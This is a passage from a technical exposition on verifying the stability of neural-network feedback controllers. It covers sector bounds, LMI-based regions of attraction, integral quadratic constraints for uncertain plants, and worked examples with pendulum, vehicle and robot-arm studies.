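These intervals can be much too wide, as Gowal and colleagues acknowledge for arbitrary networks. If both first-layer neurons in the example receive the same input, their outputs are equal, so the second-layer input never exceeds 0.5 × 0.462 = 0.231 and the correct sector is [0.98, 1]. Interval propagation gives a wider sector because it treats the neurons in a layer as if they could vary independently.

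*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020) calculates the bounds on the neurons from a set of permitted plant states, such as the positions of a car within its lane, rather than from an assumed box for the first layer.

If a ReLU neuron's input can take both signs, restricting it to a smaller interval does not tighten the sector bound. The output is zero for every negative input and equals the input for every positive one, so the sector around zero remains [0, 1] on any such interval. Sector bounds alone therefore cannot certify a bias-free ReLU network on an unstable plant, even though such a network can stabilize it. For instance, the two-neuron network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x. Constraints specific to ReLU address this problem.

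### The inequality for the decrease of V

As before, the candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = xᵀPx. Each neuron contributes one sector inequality with a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and the condition to prove is

V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2 Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0 for all (x, w) ≠ 0.

The sum is nonnegative whenever every neuron is inside its interval, so V must then decrease. Now let α, β and Λ stand for the diagonal matrices that contain the lower slopes, upper slopes and multipliers. Because x⁺ = Ax + BKw and v = Gx + Hw, the condition becomes the matrix inequality

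[ AᵀPA − P, AᵀPBK ; KᵀBᵀPA, KᵀBᵀPBK ] + Rᵀ [ −2αβΛ, (α+β)Λ ; (α+β)Λ, −2Λ ] R ≺ 0,

with R = [G, H ; 0, I].

The matrix before the plus sign gives the change in V:

- The top-left block, AᵀPA − P, is the change when all activation outputs are zero. For an unstable plant it cannot be negative definite.
- The off-diagonal blocks contain the interaction between the plant's own motion and the control. A good controller reduces V through this interaction.
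- The bottom-right block is the effect of the control by itself. It never reduces V, because even a well-chosen input moves the state away from zero if the state is already there.

The rest of the inequality contains the sector bounds. R converts the pair (x, w) into (v, w), and the matrix between Rᵀ and R holds the coefficients of the expanded sum. Its top-left block holds the coefficients of the squared neuron inputs, its bottom-right block those of the squared outputs, and the other two blocks those of the products of an input and an output.

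The top-left block of the complete inequality is AᵀPA − P − 2GᵀαβΛG. The last term has to compensate for the instability of the plant, but it vanishes when the lower slopes are zero, which is why the global sector fails.

The unknowns P and Λ enter linearly. The slopes α and β have to be fixed numbers, since otherwise a product such as αβΛ would multiply unknowns together and the problem would no longer be an SDP. The slopes depend on the box, so one chooses the box before running the solver.

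### The inequality that keeps the ellipsoid inside the box

The sector bounds hold only where the first-layer inputs are in the assumed box. Yin and colleagues therefore also require, for each first-layer neuron i,

[ v̄ᵢ², W₀,ᵢ ; W₀,ᵢᵀ, P ] ≽ 0,

where W₀,ᵢ is row i of W₀ and ≽ 0 means that the quadratic form is never negative. On the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, the largest value of (W₀,ᵢx)² is W₀,ᵢP⁻¹W₀,ᵢᵀ. The matrix inequality holds exactly when this value is at most v̄ᵢ², but it has the advantage of being linear in P. The top-left entry is the squared half-width of the box, the off-diagonal blocks give the direction in state space to which the neuron responds, and P describes the ellipsoid. Later layers need no such condition, because interval propagation has already derived their bounds from the box.

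Without this condition, we could conclude nothing about states near the edge of the box. The stable linear system from the discussion of Lyapunov functions, x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, moves from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), which is outside the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1. This system later returns to the square, but in a neural loop the local sectors may fail outside the box, and the state may never return. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, give this as the reason that the region where a sector holds does not, in general, lie entirely within the region of attraction.

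Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, show that a decrease condition on a fixed set does not by itself guarantee stability. For the unstable system x⁺ = 2x, the function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative and decreases from every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 0.5, because V has a peak at the equilibrium and the state moves away from it. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring P to be positive definite, which puts the minimum of V at the equilibrium, and by certifying only an ellipsoid that fits in the box.

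### Why the argument is not circular

The proof uses the local sectors to show that the state stays in the ellipsoid, and it uses the ellipsoid to show that the local sectors hold. It avoids circular reasoning by arguing one time step at a time.

Suppose the state x(k) is in the ellipsoid. The second matrix inequality then guarantees that all first-layer inputs are in the assumed box, and interval propagation guarantees that every later neuron is in its interval. All the sector inequalities therefore hold at time k. The first matrix inequality then gives V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) ≤ 1, so x(k+1) is also in the ellipsoid.

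The starting state is chosen inside the ellipsoid, so by induction every later state is inside it too. Each step of the induction uses the sector bounds only at a time when the state is already known to be in the ellipsoid.

Because the first inequality is strict, there is some ε > 0 such that V falls by at least ε‖x(k)‖² at every step. Since V starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, the sum of all ‖x(k)‖² is at most 1/ε, so x(k) converges to zero.

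### The example by hand

For x⁺ = 1.2x + u and u = −0.8 tanh(x), the matrices are the numbers A = 1.2, B = 1, K = −0.8, G = 1 and H = 0. With the sector [α, 1], the first inequality is

[ 0.44P − 2αλ, −0.96P + (1+α)λ ; −0.96P + (1+α)λ, 0.64P − 2λ ] ≺ 0.

The global sector has α = 0, so the top-left entry is 0.44P, which is positive. No choice of λ can repair this.

Now assume |x| ≤ 3. Since tanh(3)/3 is about 0.332, one may take α = 0.33. With P = 1 and λ = 1.5, the matrix becomes

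[ −0.55, 1.035 ; 1.035, −2.36 ].

The matrix has negative diagonal entries and a determinant of about 0.23, so it is negative definite. It stays negative definite when P and λ are scaled by the same positive factor. The second inequality reduces to 9P ≥ 1, and P = 1/9 with λ = 1/6 satisfies both. The certified set x²/9 ≤ 1 is the entire interval from −3 to 3.

To see how large the box can be, set P = 1 again and leave α and λ open. The determinant is

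−(1 − α)²λ² + (1.04 + 0.64α)λ − 0.64,

and a multiplier that makes it positive exists exactly when 1.04 + 0.64α > 1.6(1 − α), or α > 0.25. The diagonal entries are then negative as well. So the test succeeds as long as tanh(v̄)/v̄ exceeds 0.25, which is true for v̄ below about 3.997. Every starting state with |x| < 3.997 has a certificate.

The certified region is exactly the true region of attraction. At x = 3.997, tanh(x) equals x/4, so x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.2x = x and the state stays where it is. From any larger x, the control is too weak and the state grows. The boundary of the certified region is within 0.1 percent of 4, the limit for any controller with |u| ≤ 0.8.

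Such a match is special to loops this simple. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding whether a loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even when the network has a single neuron, so an efficient test is unlikely to be exact for all plants.

In the scalar loop, one could also have skipped the multiplier and checked only the two lines that bound the sector, since x⁺/x always lies between 0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8α. Aizerman's conjecture, that this shortcut also works for plants with several states, is false in general. But a version of it holds for positive systems, whose states remain nonnegative, and Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues use this to certify stability. They compute two bounding gains for the whole network and check one matrix for each. On a two-state example, their test took 0.0005 seconds, compared with 1.03 seconds for the test of Yin and colleagues, and certified a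 larger region.

### Choosing the box

In the scalar example a larger box is always better until the test suddenly fails. With more states the loss is usually gradual. To see this, add a second state that decays by itself and pushes the first one while it does:

x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ − 0.8 tanh(x₁) + 0.8x₂,  x₂⁺ = 0.6x₂.

Assume |x₁| ≤ v̄ and consider only ellipses whose axes line up with x₁ and x₂, so that the calculation can be done by hand. The slowest decay that the local sector allows for x₁, when x₂ = 0, is a factor ρ = 1.2 − 0.8 tanh(v̄)/v̄ per step. Working through the two inequalities shows that the certified ellipse can extend up to v̄ in the x₁ direction and up to v̄√(1 − ρ²) in the x₂ direction:

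| Assumed bound v̄ on x₁ | Largest certified x₂ (at x₁ = 0) | Area of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 10.1 |
| 3.5 | 0.82 | 9.1 |
| 3.9 | 0.39 | 4.8 |

A small box can hold only a small ellipse. In a large box, the sector is so loose that V barely decreases in the worst case, leaving hardly any margin for the effect of x₂. The ellipse's area is largest when v̄ is near 3.

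Yin and colleagues recommend choosing the box by giving every first-layer neuron the same half-width δ, solving the SDP for a series of values of δ, and keeping the largest ellipsoid. One can also use the union of all the ellipsoids, which lies within the region of attraction because each ellipsoid does. In their 2020 experiment, a network steered a car model with an imperfect actuator. The SDP had a solution for δ up to 0.67 with sector bounds alone, and up to 1.4 when they added information about the slope of tanh.

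This search solves an SDP repeatedly, and even a single solve may be slow. In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) describe such LMIs as computationally demanding and prone to numerical problems for networks with many neurons.

For some activation functions the solver can choose the region itself. Suppose the activation function is a saturation, sat(y), which equals y between −1 and 1 and is constant outside. The part it cuts off is q = y − sat(y). La Bella and colleagues use the known fact that

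q · (sat(y) + hx) ≥ 0 whenever |hx| ≤ 1,

for any row vector h. If y is above 1, for example, q is positive and sat(y) = 1, so the bracket cannot be negative. The vector h determines the region where the inequality is valid, and after a change of variables the solver can search for h and the ellipsoid together.

The inequality does not hold for tanh. To cover tanh, La Bella and colleagues treat the difference sat(y) − tanh(y) as another nonlinearity, which lies in the sector [0, 0.2384]. This needs no search over boxes, but it adds a second set of multipliers and makes the SDP more computationally demanding. They also offer a version that narrows the sector step by step, much like the search over δ.

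With activation functions that have slope 1 at zero, such as tanh, that version can provably certify some region around the equilibrium exactly when the linearized loop is stable. The linearized loop replaces each activation function with its tangent at zero. In a small enough box, the sector is almost a single line, so only the linearized loop remains to be checked. This result does not guarantee a region of useful size.

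### What to maximize

Once the box is fixed, many ellipsoids may satisfy both inequalities, so choosing the largest requires a measure of size. Yin and colleagues minimize the trace of P, which is the sum of 1/a² over the half-lengths a of the ellipsoid's axes. The shortest axes dominate this sum, so the solver mainly lengthens those. The result also depends on the units, since measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians changes the axes' relative weight in the sum and can change which ellipsoid is optimal.

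La Bella and colleagues search for S = P⁻¹ instead of P. They can then maximize either the logarithm of the determinant of S, which gives the ellipsoid with the largest volume, or the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid. Both problems are convex. An advantage of maximizing volume is that the choice of ellipsoid doesn't depend on the units, because changing them multiplies all volumes by the same factor. Maximizing the ball's radius is better if the loop has to withstand a disturbance of a given size from any direction.

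### Networks with biases

Biases usually move the equilibrium away from zero. Let x* be the new equilibrium state. Passing it through the network gives the input v* and output φ(v*) of every neuron at equilibrium, and the sector now has to be centered on that point. It bounds the slopes of the chords that connect (v*, φ(v*)) to the other points of the graph. For tanh on an interval from a to b, the lower slope is the smaller of the slopes of the chords to the two ends:

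α = min( (tanh b − tanh v*)/(b − v*), (tanh v* − tanh a)/(v* − a) ).

Subtracting the equilibrium values cancels the biases, so both matrix inequalities keep their form. They now apply to the deviations x − x* and w − φ(v*), the half-width of the box is measured from v*, and the ellipsoid is centered at x*.

Off-center sectors tend to be looser. A tanh neuron with v* = 0 and an interval of ±1 has a lower slope of 0.76. If v* = 1 and the interval runs from 0 to 2, the lower slope is 0.20, because tanh flattens as its input grows.

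In the scalar loop, for example, adding an output bias of 0.4093 gives u = −0.8 tanh(x) + 0.4093 and moves the equilibrium to x = 1. The condition on the lower slope is still α > 0.25, but it now holds only for |x − 1| below 0.69. The certificate therefore covers starting states between 0.31 and 1.69, while the true region of attraction stretches from −6.05 to 1.69. A quadratic V is symmetric about the equilibrium, so the certified interval cannot extend further below it than above it.

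Yin and colleagues use β = 1 as the upper slope for tanh and note that it can be tightened. Tightening doesn't help around v* = 0, where tanh has slope 1. Around v* = 1, the tangent has slope 0.42. If β stays at 1, the sector runs from about 0.42 to 1 even for a tiny box, and the test can fail on a loop whose linearization is stable. Setting β to the slope of the steepest chord on the interval solves this problem.

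### When the network does not see the whole state

Many controllers receive measurements y = Cx instead of the full state x. The first-layer inputs are then W₀Cx, so W₀C replaces W₀ in both matrix inequalities and nothing else changes. The two-state example above has this form with C = [1, 0], because its controller does not receive x₂.

The box restricts only the combinations of states that reach the network. Requiring V to decrease limits the ellipsoid in the other directions, as it did for x₂ in the table. The ellipsoid is defined over the full state, so measuring y once is generally not enough to tell whether the loop started inside it. If the controller includes an integrator or an observer, which estimates the unmeasured states from past measurements, its internal states become part of x, and the ellipsoid restricts their starting values too.

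## Uncertain plants: integral quadratic constraints for errors in the model

The ellipsoid test needs exact values for the matrices A and B, which are never available for a real plant. Motors lag behind their commands, measurements arrive late, and even a textbook pendulum contains a sine that no matrix can represent. The second theorem of Yin and colleagues covers such plants by treating the error in the model much like an activation function, as a component known only to satisfy an inequality.

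They write the plant as a nominal linear model connected to an unknown block Δ:

x⁺ = Ax + B₁q + B₂u,  p = Cx + D₁q + D₂u,  q = Δ(p).

The block Δ receives the signal p from the model and returns q, which contains everything the model leaves out. For example, suppose the motor in the scalar loop x⁺ = 1.2x + u, u = −0.8 tanh(x) does not deliver exactly the torque u. The loop becomes x⁺ = 1.2x + u + q, where q = Δ(u) is the motor's error. The theorem assumes that Δ has finite gain, does not depend on future inputs, and starts at rest.

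### Inequalities that hold over time

A sector bound compares a block's input and output at the same instant, which doesn't work for a block with memory. A lagging motor still pushes after its command has returned to zero, so at that moment q is nonzero while p is zero, and no sector contains the pair. One can still compare energies. If the block has gain at most δ, then for every time N

Σ (δ²p(k)² − q(k)²) ≥ 0,

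where the sum runs from k = 0 to N.

For a delay, even this is too crude. Suppose a signal arrives d steps late and the nominal model ignores the delay, so that q(k) = p(k−d) − p(k). A signal that flips its sign at every step can come back reversed, which makes q twice as large as p. A gain bound of 2 is too loose for most loops, and it ignores the fact that a slow signal hardly changes in d steps. Since q(k) is, up to its sign, the sum of the last d increments of p, its energy is at most d² times the energy of the increments:

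Σ (d²(p(k) − p(k−1))² − q(k)²) ≥ 0.

To evaluate this sum, one has to remember the previous value of p. In general, an integral quadratic constraint (IQC) therefore consists of a stable linear filter, a symmetric matrix M and an inequality. The filter starts at ψ(0) = 0, takes in p and q, and produces a signal r:

ψ⁺ = A_ψψ + B_ψ₁p + B_ψ₂q,  r = C_ψψ + D_ψ₁p + D_ψ₂q.

The block satisfies the IQC if Σ r(k)ᵀM r(k) ≥ 0 for every N and every input p. For the delay, the filter stores ψ(k) = p(k−1) and outputs r = (p − ψ, q). M is the diagonal matrix with entries d² and −1. The filter is used only in the proof and does not need to be built into the machine.

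These are simple constraints for four common defects:

| Defect | Output q of the block | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodeled dynamics with gain at most δ | The missing part of the response | Σ (δ²p² − q²) ≥ 0 |
| Delay of up to d steps | Delayed p minus p | Σ (d²(p(k) − p(k−1))² − q(k)²) ≥ 0 |
| Saturation at ±u_max, for commands within ±ū | The torque the motor delivers | (q − (u_max/ū)p)(p − q) ≥ 0 at each step |
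| Sine left out of the model, for angles within ±0.73 radians | θ − sin θ, with p = θ | q(0.087p − q) ≥ 0 at each step |

The last two are sector bounds, which are IQCs without a filter. Their inequalities hold at each step, so the sums are also nonnegative. Filters can also describe unmodeled dynamics more precisely. If a motor follows slow commands to within 2 percent but fast ones only to within 50 percent, a filter that amplifies the fast part of p combines both bounds into one inequality. When a block satisfies several IQCs, the solver can again search for a weighted combination of them.

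### Hard and soft constraints

Every inequality in the table holds at every finite time N, which makes it a hard IQC. A soft IQC only has to hold for the sum over all time.

A block that delays its input by one step, q(k) = p(k−1), shows the difference. Over all time, the output has the same energy as the input, so Σ (q² − p²) ≥ 0 for every input of finite energy. The constraint is soft because a sum that stops at time N includes the last input but not the output it produces one step later, and so equals −p(N)².

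The Lyapunov proof sums the changes in V from time 0 to time N, and the IQC then implies that V has not risen above its starting value. A soft constraint is not enough for this, because its sum may be negative at time N. That is a serious problem for a local certificate, since even a brief rise in V above 1 could take the state out of the box. Yin and colleagues therefore use hard IQCs, though they mention that soft ones can be used with additional theory.

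Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2010), point out that the same constraint can be hard or soft depending on the choice of filter. In the delay example, if the filter delays p by one step before squaring it, the sum becomes Σ (q(k)² − p(k−1)²), which is zero at every N. The constraint over infinite time is unchanged, because a delay does not alter the energy of a signal at any frequency. They prove that for a large class of IQCs there is a filter that makes the constraint hard. The Popov constraint, a standard example of a soft IQC, is outside this class, but an arbitrarily small change brings it inside.

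### The theorem of Megretski and Rantzer

The original stability theorem uses soft constraints and works with frequencies instead of time steps. Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, consider a stable linear system G in a loop with a causal block Δ of finite gain. (In an earlier report, Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part I*, trace the idea to Yakubovich.) Here G maps q to p, and p̂ and q̂ are the Fourier transforms of the two signals. The block satisfies the IQC with multiplier Π if

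∫ [p̂(jω) ; q̂(jω)]* Π(jω) [p̂(jω) ; q̂(jω)] dω ≥ 0

for every input p of finite energy, where * denotes the conjugate transpose. A filter Ψ and matrix M give the multiplier Π = Ψ*MΨ. The loop has finite gain from outside disturbances to all its signals if three conditions hold:

- For every τ between 0 and 1, the loop of G and τΔ is well posed, which means that its equations have a unique solution that does not depend on future disturbances.
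- For every such τ, the block τΔ satisfies the IQC.
- For some ε > 0, [G(jω) ; I]* Π(jω) [G(jω) ; I] ≼ −εI at every frequency ω.

The block's signals always satisfy the inequality, but by the last condition the signals that G can produce violate it at every frequency, so no nonzero signal of finite energy can circulate without outside input. The factor τ is needed to rule out signals that grow forever. At τ = 0 the block is disconnected and the loop is stable because G is. The last condition keeps the loop's gain below the same bound as τ increases, so τ can increase by a fixed small step without destabilizing the loop, and finitely many such steps reach τ = 1.

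If the block has gain at most δ, then Π is diagonal with entries δ² and −1. For a single signal, the last condition becomes δ|G(jω)| < 1 at every frequency, which is the small-gain test for a linear system. For more general rational multipliers, the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma again replaces the conditions at infinitely many frequencies with one LMI.

Jin and Lavaei note that the condition on τΔ holds automatically if Π gives p a nonnegative weight and q a nonpositive one. However, the condition is an obstacle for neural controllers on unstable plants, because at τ = 0 the activation functions output zero, which violates a local sector such as [0.33, 1]. The time-domain version by Seiler and colleagues avoids this problem, since only Δ itself has to satisfy the IQC and G may be unstable. But it requires a hard IQC and a positive semidefinite P, while P can be any symmetric matrix in the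 LMI from the frequency condition. In *Connections between integral quadratic constraints and dissipativity* (2024), Khong and Lanzon show that hard IQC theory also recovers a newer dissipativity test that includes the classical soft theorem and allows unstable components.

### The enlarged state and the robust region of attraction

The second theorem of Yin and colleagues combines a hard IQC for the plant's error with local sectors for the neurons. Because the IQC contains a filter, the Lyapunov function has to depend on the filter's state too. They stack both states into ζ = (x, ψ), set V(ζ) = ζᵀPζ, and require

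V(ζ⁺) − V(ζ) + 2 Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) + rᵀMr < 0 for all (ζ, w, q) ≠ 0.

This is an LMI in P, the multipliers λᵢ and the matrix M, and the solver can choose M from a family of valid matrices. As before, another LMI for each first-layer neuron keeps the ellipsoid inside the box.

With an exact model, V fell at every step. Now rᵀMr may be negative at some steps, when the block releases energy that it stored earlier, and V may rise there. But the sum of rᵀMr is nonnegative at every N, so adding up the inequality gives

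V(ζ(N+1)) ≤ V(ζ(0)) − ε Σ ‖ζ(k)‖².

V therefore never exceeds its starting value, the state stays in the ellipsoid, and ζ converges to zero.

At the start ψ = 0, so only the upper left block of P matters, which Yin and colleagues call P_x. The ellipsoid xᵀP_x x ≤ 1 lies in the robust region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop converges for every block in the allowed set. The objective is again a trace, this time of P_x.

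For the scalar loop with a motor error of gain at most 0.2, one can find the certificate by hand. Take V = x² and multiply the inequality for the motor, Σ (0.04u² − q²) ≥ 0, by 20. If w = tanh(x) equals s times x, the condition for the worst q is

(1.2 − 0.8s)² · 20/19 + 0.512s² < 1.

The left side is 1 at s = 0.3125 and 0.68 at s = 1, and it is convex, so it stays below 1 in between. The test therefore succeeds if the lower slope α of the sector exceeds 0.3125, compared with 0.25 for a perfect motor. This reduces the certified range from |x| < 3.997 to |x| < 3.189.

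A larger range is impossible because the allowed errors include a motor that always delivers 80 percent of the torque. The system is then x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.64 tanh(x), which stays at x = 3.189 if it starts there. The certificate also covers motors with lags, nonlinearities or errors that vary over time, if the gain of the error is at most 0.2. If the error can reach 75 percent, no certified region remains, because the motor may deliver too little torque to stabilize the system even near zero.

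### The pendulum experiment

The 2020 certificate for the pendulum and its network of 64 tanh neurons relies on this theorem. Yin and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, drawing the torque at random from a distribution whose mean was the network's output. After training, they used the network's output itself as the torque.

The proof uses a sector bound on the omitted sine term and also a bound on its slope, which lies between 0 and 0.2548 for angles within ±0.73 radians. The slope bound enters through an IQC that links successive time steps. For the network, the assumed box keeps every first-layer input within ±0.1, where tanh is nearly linear and lies in the sector [0.997, 1]. The box also limits the torque the network can request to some value ū, so the motor's saturation at 0.7 Nm lies in the sector [0.7/ū, 1].

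The certified region is an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular velocity. It lies inside both the box and the strip of angles where the bounds on the sine hold. Yin and colleagues plot the ellipse with simulated trajectories but do not report its area.

The proof uses only the sine's bounds, so it also applies to other gravity terms that satisfy them. It would need further blocks to cover a different mass or length, or the error from modeling the pendulum in discrete time steps. In their vehicle experiment, Yin and colleagues add a block for an actuator error with gain at most 0.1.

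### Compared with training on many simulators

A common way to prepare a controller for an imperfect model is to train it on many simulators, with masses, friction coefficients and delays drawn at random for each run. A certificate adds a guarantee about the worst case. If the trained controller stabilizes all of 10,000 randomly drawn plants, the probability of failure is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for plants drawn from the same distribution. If the loop fails only when ten independent parameters all lie in the worst tenth of their ranges, uniform sampling finds such a plant about once in ten billion draws. An IQC test that succeeds for the whole range rules out instability at this combination without sampling it. The test also covers errors that no simulator parameter represents, such as an unmodeled vibration, as long as their gain is within the bound.

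The certificate requires an explicit set that is known to contain the real plant. Training on sampled simulators does not, and the controller may still work on the real machine even if every simulator differs from it, although nothing guarantees that. A larger set is more likely to contain the real plant, but it shrinks the certified region and eventually makes the test fail. Measurements alone can't establish a gain bound, because the bound must hold for every input and engineers can test only some, so they also need assumptions about the machine's physics. Simulators can also include impacts or sticking friction, for which a useful quadratic inequality may be hard to find.

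The two methods work well together: one can train on many simulators and then try to certify the result.

### Bounds on each entry of the matrices

Engineers often know only a range for each physical parameter. Zhang and Xu derive a stability certificate for this case from assumed lower and upper bounds on every entry of A and B in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (2025).

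The ellipsoid test contains AᵀPA, which is quadratic in A. Zhang and Xu rewrite it as a larger LMI in which A and B appear only linearly. Every matrix within the bounds is a weighted average of corner matrices, in which each entry is at its minimum or maximum, so checking the LMI at the corners with a common P and common multipliers is enough. Because P is the same at every corner, the certificate remains valid even if the entries change from step to step.

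With n states and m inputs, there can be 2^(n(n+m)) corners, so Zhang and Xu also derive three relaxed tests that don't list them. One gives every uncertain entry its own multiplier, much like a gain bound for a separate small block. The three tests succeed on exactly the same problems but differ in size.

They tried the tests on the network that Yin and colleagues trained, with a linearized pendulum whose friction coefficient was 0.05 instead of 0.5. For lengths between 0.49 and 0.51 meters, the corner test certified an ellipse of area 1.561 in 3.0 seconds, and the fastest relaxed test certified one of area 1.560 in 0.5 seconds. The time difference was much larger for carts connected by springs, with stiffness and damping uncertain by 5 percent. With three carts, the corner test took 673 seconds. The fastest relaxed test took 0.17 seconds and certified a region less than 1 percent smaller.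 With four carts, the corner test did not finish within three hours, while the relaxed test took 0.32 seconds.

Bounding each entry independently can make the set larger than necessary. The pendulum's length affects several entries at once, so the set also includes combinations of values that no single length produces.

### Measured trajectories instead of a model

Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2026), compute the set of possible plants from measurements. One application is a network that engineers trained in a simulator and now want to run on a physical machine for which they have no model. They record the states and inputs over n + m steps and arrange them as columns of matrices, so that a linear plant satisfies

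X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋ + E,

where X₋ contains the states, U₋ the inputs, X₊ the states one step later, and E the unknown noise. Without noise, the data determine A and B completely if the rows of X₋ and U₋ together are linearly independent, and the test is then as strong as with a known model. With noise, many pairs (A, B) fit the data. Given a bound on E, their LMI certifies the loop for all of these pairs at once and does not require identifying any particular model.

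The experiment used the same pendulum network and a recording of only three steps, or 0.06 seconds. The certified area was 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with it. The noise was very small, with a total size over the three steps of at most about 0.0007, measured in radians and radians per second.

The method replaces the model with assumptions about the data. The plant has to be linear, so one would have to count the effect of the pendulum's sine as noise, and the bound on that noise cannot come from the same recording. The recording also has to be informative enough, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may not be if it comes from the closed loop. Near the equilibrium a tanh network is almost linear, so the input is nearly a fixed combination of the states. The data then cannot separate the effect of the input from the plant's own motion.

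### Deviation from a trusted loop

A robot arm may have to follow a moving target rather than converge to an equilibrium, and its engineers may already have a conventional design that they trust. Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, use IQCs to bound how far the neural loop can deviate from a reference loop based on such a design.

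Let y be the output of the neural loop, ŷ that of the reference loop, π the network and π* the reference controller. The difference between the two control inputs splits into

π(y) − π*(ŷ) = [π(y) − π(ŷ)] + [π(ŷ) − π*(ŷ)].

The first bracket is the deviation y − ŷ multiplied by partial derivatives of the network, and these derivatives have computable bounds. The second is the training error, the amount by which the network fails to imitate the reference controller. One IQC describes the training error, and another describes the error in the plant model. Both loops start in the same state, so the deviation starts at zero whatever that state is.

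The analysis yields a number γ with ‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²). Since the square root is at most ‖y − ŷ‖ + 2‖ŷ‖, it follows for γ < 1 that

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · ‖ŷ‖.

In 2023, Zenati and colleagues studied a simulated robot arm with one joint and obtained γ = 0.0567, which limits the deviation to 12 percent of the reference output. The ratio that γ bounds peaked at about 0.045 in one simulated run and 0.051 in another, so the bound was fairly tight for this arm. The bound relies on a limit for the training error that they read from a graph.

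They also simulated an Apollo-style lander descending to Mars, controlled by a network with three layers of 40 neurons. The bounds on the deviation ranged from 9.9 to 19.9 percent for the three position coordinates and from 1.2 to 2.4 percent for the velocities. The journal version, *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026), uses the same two case studies.

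Two simulated descents in the 2023 version stayed within the bounds, but one of them ended in a failed landing. This can happen because the bounds limit the deviation's energy over the whole descent, not the error at touchdown. One horizontal coordinate starts 5.6 kilometers from zero, so a deviation of 10 percent can amount to hundreds of meters. Zenati and colleagues also prove a theorem that bounds the largest deviation at any moment, but the software they used can compute only the energy ratio.

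## Tighter descriptions of activation functions

A test based only on sector bounds has to prove stability even for behavior that no tanh or ReLU neuron can produce, because the bounds allow it. For example, if a neuron's input stays at 1 while its output alternates between 0 and 1, every input-output pair lies in the sector [0, 1], but a fixed function can't return two different outputs for the same input. The sector also allows an output to jump from 0 to 1.1 when the input rises from 1 to 1.1, and it allows two neurons that receive the same input to return different outputs.

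The slope restriction that LipSDP uses excludes these cases. For any two points (v, w) and (v′, w′) on the graph of tanh or ReLU, it gives

(w − w′)((v − v′) − (w − w′)) ≥ 0.

Let s = v − w, the part of the input that the activation function removes. The inequality becomes (w − w′)(s − s′) ≥ 0, so w and s never move in opposite directions. If the second point is (0, 0), this is the sector bound. The tighter tests take the second point from another neuron or the same neuron at another time.

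### Comparing a neuron with its own past

Plot w against s. The curve passes through zero and never falls. Let F(s) be the area between the curve and the horizontal axis from 0 to s, which is never negative because w and s have the same sign. When the neuron moves from s(k−1) to s(k), this area changes by at most w(k)(s(k) − s(k−1)). On the way up, w(k) is the greatest height of the curve between the two points, and on the way down it is the least. Adding up the steps, with s(−1) = 0, gives

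Σ w(k)(s(k) − s(k−1)) ≥ F(s(N)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to N. This is the off-by-one IQC, which Yin and colleagues take from work by Lessard, Recht and Packard on optimization algorithms.

Individual terms in the sum can be negative. If the input of a tanh neuron rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.5, the two terms are 0.182 and −0.093. The area gained in the first step is always at least as large as the area lost in the second. For the impossible neuron whose output alternates between 0 and 1, however, the sum drops by 1 every second step and soon violates the inequality.

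If local slope limits m and L are known, the same argument works with w − mv in place of w and Lv − w in place of s. The filter must store one number per neuron, so the Lyapunov function depends on these numbers as well as on the plant's state. Because the sum is nonnegative at every N, the constraint is hard and can be used directly in the theorem for uncertain plants.

### The vehicle experiment

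In 2020 Yin and colleagues measured the benefit on a simulated car keeping its lane at 28 meters per second, about 100 km/h. The car's four states are its distance from the lane edge, its heading relative to the road, and the rates at which these two change. A network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons sets the angle of the front wheels, which saturates at 30 degrees. The network was trained by reinforcement learning on roads of randomly varying curvature, but the certificate applies to a straight road and an actuator error of up to 10 percent.

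With every first-layer input limited to ±0.6, tanh lies in the sector [0.895, 1] and has a slope between 0.71 and 1. Adding the off-by-one IQC to the sector bounds reduced the trace of P_x from 4.4 to 2.9 and raised the determinant of its inverse from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The volume of the certified ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the volume grew by a factor of about 1.85. Yin and colleagues describe the volume as proportional to the determinant itself, which would give a factor of 3.4.

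The test can succeed with much looser sectors once it also limits how the outputs change over time. The largest feasible box grows from ±0.67 to ±1.4, so the lower slope of the first-layer sectors can fall from 0.87 to 0.63.

### Zames–Falb multipliers

The comparison does not have to be with the previous step. For any shift j,

Σ w(k)s(k) ≥ Σ w(k)s(k−j),

where signals outside the interval from 0 to N count as zero. This follows from the rearrangement inequality: if two lists of numbers have the same order, the sum of products is largest when one pairs the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The values of w and s have the same order, and a shift only pairs them differently.

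One can now combine many shifts with weights mⱼ:

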